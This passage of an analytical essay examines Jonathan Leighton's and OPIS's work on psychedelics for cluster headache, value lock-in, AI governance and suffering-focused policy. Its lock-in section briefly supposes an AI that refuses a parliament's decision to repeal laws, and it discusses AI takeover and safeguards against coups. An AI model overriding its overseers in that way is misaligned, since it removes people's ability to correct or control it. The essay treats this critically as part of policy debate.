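OPIS says its efforts led to this approval "through one of the partnerships we established". It lists TheraPsil, a Canadian non-profit that helps patients obtain psilocybin, among its collaborators. The court's judgment shows that TheraPsil's legal adviser represented Lance and that a pharmacist who works with TheraPsil supported the request. OPIS may well have helped bring the case about, but the only evidence of its role is its own statement.

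### How good is the evidence for psychedelics?

Much of the early evidence came from patients who had treated themselves. *Response of cluster headache to psilocybin and LSD* (2006) describes interviews with 53 of them. Twenty-two of 26 psilocybin users said the drug stopped attacks, and 25 of 48 said it ended a cluster period, the weeks or months when attacks keep returning.

In another comment as jonleighton, Leighton called the existing evidence "overwhelming". He argued that the huge number of patient reports essentially rules out the possibility that psychedelics have no effect. He pointed out that patients generally find cannabis ineffective, while some chronic cases end after a few doses of a psychedelic. The comparison with cannabis is a good argument, because if hope or natural recovery fully explained the reports, patients should report that cannabis works too.

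But psilocybin has a much stronger reputation among these patients, so they may expect more from it. Cluster periods usually end without treatment, and people are most likely to try something new when their attacks are worst. Patients whom psilocybin did not help also have less reason to talk about it.

Clinical trials can deal with these problems, but the completed ones are very small. At Yale, Schindler, Sewell and colleagues randomly assigned patients to three doses of either psilocybin or placebo, about five days apart (*Exploratory investigation of a patient-informed low-dose psilocybin pulse regimen*, 2022). They later gave psilocybin to ten of the same patients (*Psilocybin pulse regimen reduces cluster headache attack frequency*, 2024). In Denmark, Madsen, Petersen and colleagues treated ten people with chronic cluster headaches with psilocybin (*CCH attack frequency reduction after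 psilocybin correlates with hypothalamic functional connectivity*, 2024).

Two larger trials of LSD have begun, one in Basel in 2019 (DataLookout, *Lysergic Acid Diethylamide (LSD) as Treatment for Cluster Headache*) and a Dutch one in April 2025 (ClinicalTrialsFinder, *LSD to Improve Cluster Headache Impact Trial*).

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psilocybin, Yale, first round (Schindler and colleagues) | 14 analysed | 8 on psilocybin, 6 on placebo | Change of −3.2 attacks a week with psilocybin, +0.03 with placebo; p = 0.251 |
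| Psilocybin, Yale, second round (Schindler and colleagues) | 10 | Before and after; no placebo | 18.4 attacks a week fell to 9.8; p = 0.013 |
| Psilocybin, Denmark (Madsen and colleagues) | 10 | Before and after; no placebo | 31% fewer attacks on average |
| LSD, Basel (DataLookout) | 30 planned | Three doses of 100 µg against placebo; each patient gets both | Recruiting at last update, February 2025 |
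| LSD, Netherlands (ClinicalTrialsFinder) | 65 planned | 25 µg every three days for three weeks against placebo | Listed as recruiting |

The first Yale round is the only completed trial in the table with a placebo group. Its p-value means that if psilocybin had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Schindler and colleagues called the efficacy results negative, "owing in part to the small number of participants". With only 14 patients, they could easily have missed a real benefit. The effect looked larger in chronic patients than in episodic ones, but each of those groups had even fewer patients.

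Attacks fell much more in the second round, by almost half, from an average of 18.4 a week to 9.8. But these ten patients had averaged 9.6 a week before the first round, so they ended up about where they had started. Psilocybin may have caused the drop, or the patients may have returned during an unusually bad spell that would have passed anyway. Without a placebo group, it is impossible to tell which.

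The Danish results have the same weakness, though one patient had no attacks for 21 weeks, which is striking in a chronic case. In the first Yale round, patients who felt the drug more strongly did not improve more, which is weak evidence against a pure placebo effect.

All three psilocybin trials tested whether the drug prevents attacks. Many patients also say that psychedelics stop an attack that has already begun. Leighton thinks a trial of DMT, a fast-acting psychedelic, could show this with very few participants. He says there are few trials because patients are hard to recruit and research is hard to fund when companies cannot easily patent the drugs. Recruitment was hard at Yale, where researchers pre-screened 238 candidates to find 16 participants.

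Patient reports and small trials make a benefit plausible, perhaps likely, but "overwhelming" is too strong. Leighton also argues that people in extreme pain have a right to try psychedelics even if doubts remain, which is a better argument for cases like Lance's. Health Canada's official accepted that psilocybin had worked for Lance but still wanted at least one favourable clinical trial. Lance had considered suicide and had already responded to a low dose, so his own experience was arguably more relevant than the average result in other patients. But a health service deciding whether to offer psilocybin to thousands of patients, a few of whom might be at risk of psychosis, has good reason to wait for larger trials.

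## AI, lasting values and compassionate government

Leighton wrote about advanced AI before he founded OPIS. "Where We're Headed", chapter 13 of his 2011 book, discusses the Singularity at some length. This is a hypothetical point at which machines become more intelligent than people and technology changes too fast for anyone to predict the results. The chapter also mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of such machines.

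Leighton made a fuller argument in a late 2022 EA Forum post, shortly before *The Tango of Ethics* came out. The post is about value lock-in, which occurs when one set of values controls the future for a very long time and is hard to change. He fears that cruel or indifferent values could become permanent, and he wants compassionate ones in place first.

### Why Leighton is in a hurry

A totalitarian government could use AI to entrench its power, even if the AI were not in charge. Leighton finds this plausible in Russia or China, or even in the United States if events went badly there. Past dictators eventually died, and they depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. A regime with an automated police force and army would need much less human cooperation, and its machines could keep enforcing its rules after its founder died. Extreme suffering could then continue with nobody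 able to stop it.

Leighton thinks that values could be locked in well before humanity agrees on ethics, and that even a partial lock-in could be difficult to escape. He thinks full agreement is unnecessary because people already know the core principles. Extreme suffering is terrible whoever experiences it. People have physical and emotional needs, and blissful experiences make their lives feel worthwhile. Causing harm for the greater good conflicts with strong moral intuitions, and cooperation usually serves everyone better than confrontation. He considers these principles robust enough to start entrenching now.

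Leighton also links OPIS's present work to the distant future. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do the full range of human intellectual work. If its designers told it to adopt human values, it might learn them from how people treat one another and animals. Relieving suffering today would then help make compassion normal and teach it to the AGI. Leighton does not say this is the most likely course of events.

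Leighton's pessimism about what happens by default has some support. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* argues that nearly all past societies committed atrocities, often without recognising them as such, and that moral errors do more damage as people gain power. History is good evidence that ordinary people can accept cruelty. But many societies later gave up slavery or judicial torture, which they could do only because nobody had locked in their ancestors' values.

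### MacAskill's case for waiting

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had recommended nearly the opposite policy in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He granted that a Nazi or Stalinist lock-in would have been a nightmare, but he thought locking in the values of any time or place would be terrible in many respects. He wanted people to have time to reflect, even for centuries. He also warned that anyone who tried to lock in values through an AGI might lose control of it, and argued that rival powers would have less reason to race for lock-in if everyone knew it was ruled out.

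Leighton replied by asking how anyone could ensure compassionate government without lock-in, and whether we wouldn't want that kind of lock-in. The answer depends partly on probabilities. Suppose permanent totalitarianism would reduce value by 5 units and a permanent but well-meant moral mistake would reduce it by 1. If compassionate people wait, totalitarians have a 20% chance of locking in their values, and otherwise all goes well. If compassionate people try to lock in their own values first, they have a 30% chance of succeeding, but half of those successes would include a permanent mistake. If they fail, they face the same 20% risk of totalitarian lock-in, unless their attempt has started a race.

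| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Wait | 20% × 5 = 1.00 |
| Try, with no race | 30% × 0.5 + 70% × 1.00 = 0.85 |
| Try, and a race raises the totalitarians' chance to 30% | 30% × 0.5 + 70% × 1.50 = 1.20 |

With these invented numbers, attempting a compassionate lock-in is slightly better than waiting if it provokes nobody and clearly worse if it starts a race. So Leighton needs to show that a flawed compassionate lock-in would be better than a totalitarian one, and also that the attempt has a fair chance of success and wouldn't make rivals more dangerous.

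Leighton's argument is strongest on timing, because a plan to reflect for centuries fails if someone else acts within decades. MacAskill's later work is closer to Leighton's on this point. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of MacAskill's essays, argues that persistent path-dependence, in which early events keep shaping what follows, is likely to arrive soon. MacAskill still wants to keep options open, partly through explicitly temporary commitments. For example, governments could sign a treaty on AI that expires after ten years unless they renew it.

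Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes more specific measures. Developers could require AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and could limit even senior executives' access to it. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and have more than one branch of government oversee it. These measures are a better first response than a compassionate lock-in because they would guard against the takeover Leighton fears without anyone having to decide which values should last forever.

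MacAskill also has the stronger argument about how much people still have to learn. He asked which beings, including artificial ones, have moral status. Leighton found the question puzzling because he thinks any being that can suffer deserves moral concern. That settles the ethical question for anyone who agrees with him, but it leaves open which beings can suffer, and a permanent mistake about that could affect trillions of them. Leighton also concedes that his principles don't provide an objectively correct way to make decisions. An AGI would need some way to decide what to do when, for instance, preventing extreme suffering required harming somebody else.

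People also agree on the principles less than Leighton suggests. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, notes that moral views vary hugely around the world. It warns that many people who develop AI lean towards a utilitarianism that would fill the cosmos with blissful machines, even at the risk of human extinction. Leighton rejects that goal because he sees no urgency in creating happy beings. But while nearly everyone can agree that less extreme suffering is better, they may not agree that reducing it should come before everything else, and a small group that locked in Leighton's priority would also be imposing a minority view.

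MacAskill and Leighton agree about the Golden Rule. MacAskill thought longtermists should promote general moral principles like it because they would stay relevant as circumstances changed. Leighton would apply the rule explicitly to all sentient beings and rank actions by their urgency. People can spread that principle by persuasion and leave later generations free to correct it.

### What an AI learns from people

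Leighton's claim that an AGI may learn from society's treatment of suffering fits current AI only loosely. Language models first learn from text, so they are trained on what people write about farms and hospitals, not on what happens inside them. The two can differ greatly. For example, the people who write most about factory farming are often its critics, so the text may express more sympathy for hens than most shoppers show.

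*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* describes public discussion of suffering risks as "a weak but accumulating form of alignment", since the discussion may later shape AI systems. This influence is probably weak, as the paper says, because developers choose and filter the training text, then train the model further towards the behaviour they want. These decisions can outweigh a great deal of public writing.

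For example, OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, has models follow the instructions of developers and users within limits that OpenAI sets. This does not require a model to infer its values from how humanity behaves.

However, human practices will still influence a model that follows instructions, because its users' requests reflect them. If a poultry company asks how to fit more birds into a shed, the answer depends on whether the model's definition of harm includes harm to chickens. Leighton is therefore right that present attitudes matter, though mostly through what users ask for and what developers decide to allow. A national ban on cages might influence both, but a morphine programme in Burkina Faso would hardly affect either, and the best reason to support it is still that it would relieve patients' pain.

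### A benevolent machine or many cooperating powers

Leighton considers two ways compassionate values could last. If an AGI takes control, he wants it to resemble the most compassionate possible dictator, one that tries to eradicate extreme suffering without threatening people or unduly restricting their freedom. If no AGI takes over, he wants a world of many powers, all with stable incentives to cooperate.

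Leighton himself has doubts about an AI dictator. He mentions that Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher who co-founded the Consilience Project, calls the idea messianic. The machine would also need a precise version of xNU+, Leighton's combination of priority for extreme suffering with respect for people's wish to live. A person can manage with a vague balance between the two, but an all-powerful machine that put ending extreme suffering first, and considered everything else only to break ties, would have a reason to end all sentient life.

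A world of many powers has a different problem, which Leighton, following Schmachtenberger, calls a multipolar trap. Suppose two countries can each develop a dangerous technology carefully or race ahead. If both are careful, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1 instead of 3.

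A treaty that fines racers 2 would solve this. A country facing a careful rival would then get 2 by racing and 3 by being careful. A country facing a racer would get −1 by racing and 0 by being careful. But if inspectors catch fewer than half of the violations, the expected fine falls below 1 and racing becomes the better choice again. Reliable inspection is therefore as important as goodwill, and somebody needs the power to collect the fine. Schmachtenberger worries that too little central power makes catastrophes more likely, and that too much can easily lead to dystopia.

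Leighton emphasizes goodwill more. He told Sentientism that people who feel heard tend to become more responsive, and he hopes this can lead to cooperation between governments. In the example, goodwill could make each country less willing to gain at the other's expense. His interviewer asked how compassion would work against totalitarians and others who act in bad faith. Leighton hoped for a mass movement, since most people do not want such governments to control them, but he added that "you can't just talk peace and love" without considering how the system works. A mass movement is a reasonable hope in a democracy, but it is least likely to succeed against the automated dictatorship that worries him most.

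### *Compassionate Governance*

The 2022 post announced plans for a report and a full-length film about a more compassionate world. Adam Ford's two-part interview with Leighton in September 2023 also covered compassionate governance, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. *World Governance Approaches to Suffering* dates OPIS's work on the guide to late 2023. OPIS published it in June 2025 as *Compassionate Governance: A Strategic Guide to Preventing and Alleviating Global Suffering*.

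The guide covers ethics, game theory, complex systems, trust-building and conflict resolution, and ends with a long list of policies to prevent suffering in humans, animals and potentially machines. Its section on AI argues that people should try to keep control. It draws on the AI ethicist Nell Watson, on Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now works on its risks, and on PauseAI, which campaigns to stop developers from building the most powerful systems. Holly Elmore, co-founder of PauseAI US, was on the launch panel with campaigners for animals and for peace between Israelis and Palestinians.

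OPIS recommends that democracies make wider use of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public study an issue and propose policies. It expects these assemblies to make decisions more transparent, more evidence-based, and focused more on particular issues than on party platforms. It also wants countries to move away from first-past-the-post elections, where the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority, and to make more use of open-source government.

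These reforms might make governments more responsive to voters, but hens and future machines cannot vote. If most voters want cheap eggs, a parliament that represents them better may be no kinder to hens. A citizens' assembly could do more, because its members would have time to hear evidence about factory farms before deciding. OPIS assumes that people who learn about suffering will want to prevent it. This is plausible, but governments could test it by holding assemblies on farming and seeing what they recommend.

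OPIS's call for human control is in some tension with Leighton's earlier wish to lock values in. In 2022 he wrote that if an irrecoverable loss of control might happen anyway, people would need to give AI the right values beforehand, provided this was technically possible. He can therefore consistently treat control as the main plan and good values as a backup. But he also suggested that locking in compassionate values was desirable in itself, which is harder to reconcile with human control. A future parliament that can correct a mistake about which machines suffer can also repeal the laws that protect animals, and an AI that refused to carry out the repeal would no longer be under that parliament's control.

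A constitution is a possible compromise. It would give compassionate values some protection because it is hard to amend, but later generations could still correct mistakes. This is much weaker than lock-in, and it fits better with Leighton's remark to Sentientism that nobody can control a complex system and people can only "nudge things in the right direction".

### AI that does what society wants

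Leighton continued to develop these ideas in 2026. *Governing to prevent the worst suffering* (Thakur, 2026) introduces an article he wrote for the Techplomacy Foundation's magazine. Leighton's article argues for making suffering prevention central to government, with examples ranging from patients dying without morphine to autonomous weapons that nobody can switch off. It also discusses how to talk about compassion in a security briefing without being laughed at.

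*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, a paper by Leighton and David Veldran (2026) released in the same month, distinguishes human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals, and uncontrolled AI that faithfully follows society's flawed values. Leighton and Veldran think policymakers have almost entirely overlooked the last. Such an AI might expand factory farming because people want cheap meat, or improve whatever a society measures while neglecting suffering it does not measure. They want governments and developers to assess how AI systems affect suffering, keep responsible human control and cooperate internationally.

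This is the most useful part of Leighton's work on AI because it identifies a danger that would remain even if engineers learned to make AI do exactly what society wants. Stewart provides independent evidence of the gap. In *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, he reports that he and Ronen Bar analysed intergovernmental AI frameworks and found that they systematically excluded animals' interests. The few that mentioned animals usually treated them as resources or parts of an ecosystem.

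But human control does not solve the problem of flawed values, since the people in control may share them. Leighton and Veldran's own examples of human misuse include mass surveillance and the use of AI to optimise factory farms. The value of human control therefore depends almost entirely on whether it is "responsible". Their list is also very broad, placing unemployment and intrusive monitoring at work alongside bioweapons, although OPIS exists to prioritise the most intense suffering.

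Some of the dangers on the list are s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides them into side effects of large projects, harms that someone intends, and suffering that arises in nature. Leighton and Veldran give examples of each, such as machines that suffer as a by-product of other work, an AI that hurts people to deter resistance, and the spread of wild animal suffering. Leighton agrees that s-risks are important but objects that effective altruists too easily accept smaller disasters. Someone in agony suffers just as much in a small disaster as in a large one. This is a good reason not to ignore smaller disasters, but it doesn't justify giving them equal resources, because OPIS also aims to help as many individuals as possible.

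The Center for Reducing Suffering, which Vinding co-founded, made a related proposal in its 2026 paper *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*. The paper calls for a field of research on how rules and institutions for AI could reduce suffering. Researchers would look for problems where AI has the most influence on suffering, solutions are feasible and few others are working. They would also study whether existing proposals, such as those against bioweapons or concentrated power, reduce suffering and how to improve them. Leighton wants governments to adopt preventing intense suffering as a moral priority, while the Center asks only that suffering receive explicit attention, which people can support even if they think other things matter as much. The Center's approach is probably easier for governments to accept, but it leaves open what they should do when reducing suffering conflicts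 with their other aims.

### Machines that might suffer

In the Sentientism interview, the host suggested that humanity might soon create trillions of artificial beings that could suffer, and so become an "evil creator" without realising it. Leighton said the problem was not simply technological. He thought that once such beings became possible, somebody would probably make them unless there was a global agreement, so he regarded compassionate government worldwide as the strongest safeguard. He also thought intervening against suffering in artificial beings might be less controversial in some ways than helping wild animals, because it would not interfere with nature.

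David Pearce, who shares much of Leighton's ethics, thinks this danger does not exist. In his slides on HedWeb, he conjectures that ordinary digital computers cannot bind separate pieces of information into one unified experience. If he is right, even a superintelligent computer has no feelings and no more moral status than a rock. But it would be reckless to build trillions of machines that might be sentient, relying on this conjecture.

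*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) warns against attributing either too little or too much welfare to AI systems. Attributing too little could lead people to mistreat AI systems as they have farm animals, but on a larger scale, and attributing too much could waste help that people and animals need. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) argues that AI ethics already focuses too much on speculative machine minds and too little on documented harms to people. This criticism applies only partly to Leighton, whose first priority is relieving present suffering and whose paper with Veldran covers surveillance and addictive products.

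Not creating such machines would avoid much of the problem, and *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* argues that governments could pursue prevention without an outright ban. Leighton has a simple reason to favour prevention, because he thinks nobody misses out when a possible being never comes to exist. Someone who values happy digital lives would count their absence as a loss. Prevention would also avoid a conflict between protecting AIs and controlling them, since people who need to retrain, deceive or switch off a dangerous AI could harm it if it had feelings.

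### Technology for wild animals

Leighton thinks people could soon relieve most direct causes of suffering with existing means, but he calls wild animal suffering the big exception. Some help is already possible, and he gave Sentientism the examples of vaccination, contraception, habitat restoration and rescue from natural disasters. He also raised the possibility of using bioengineering to reduce wild animals' ability to feel pain, but acknowledged that this would probably be very controversial today.

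Leighton asks people who regard nature as sacred whether they would change places with a wild animal. The thought experiment is effective against a romantic picture of nature, but it doesn't show that any particular intervention would work. Pain warns animals of injury, so a deer that felt much less of it might walk on a broken leg. Vaccinating deer might also lead to more of them starving in winter, unless people also gave them contraceptives. Leighton accepts that intervention can be risky and says nobody should rush it, but he thinks refusing an intervention that could be effective would be extremely uncompassionate.

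Pearce is more ambitious. HedWeb's *100 year plan* presents AI, gene editing and gene drives as ways to turn the level of suffering in nature into "an adjustable parameter". A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of about half, so it can spread through a whole wild population. It may also be very hard to reverse. MacAskill's argument for keeping options open is therefore a reason to start with vaccines and contraception, which people can stop using if they turn out to do harm.
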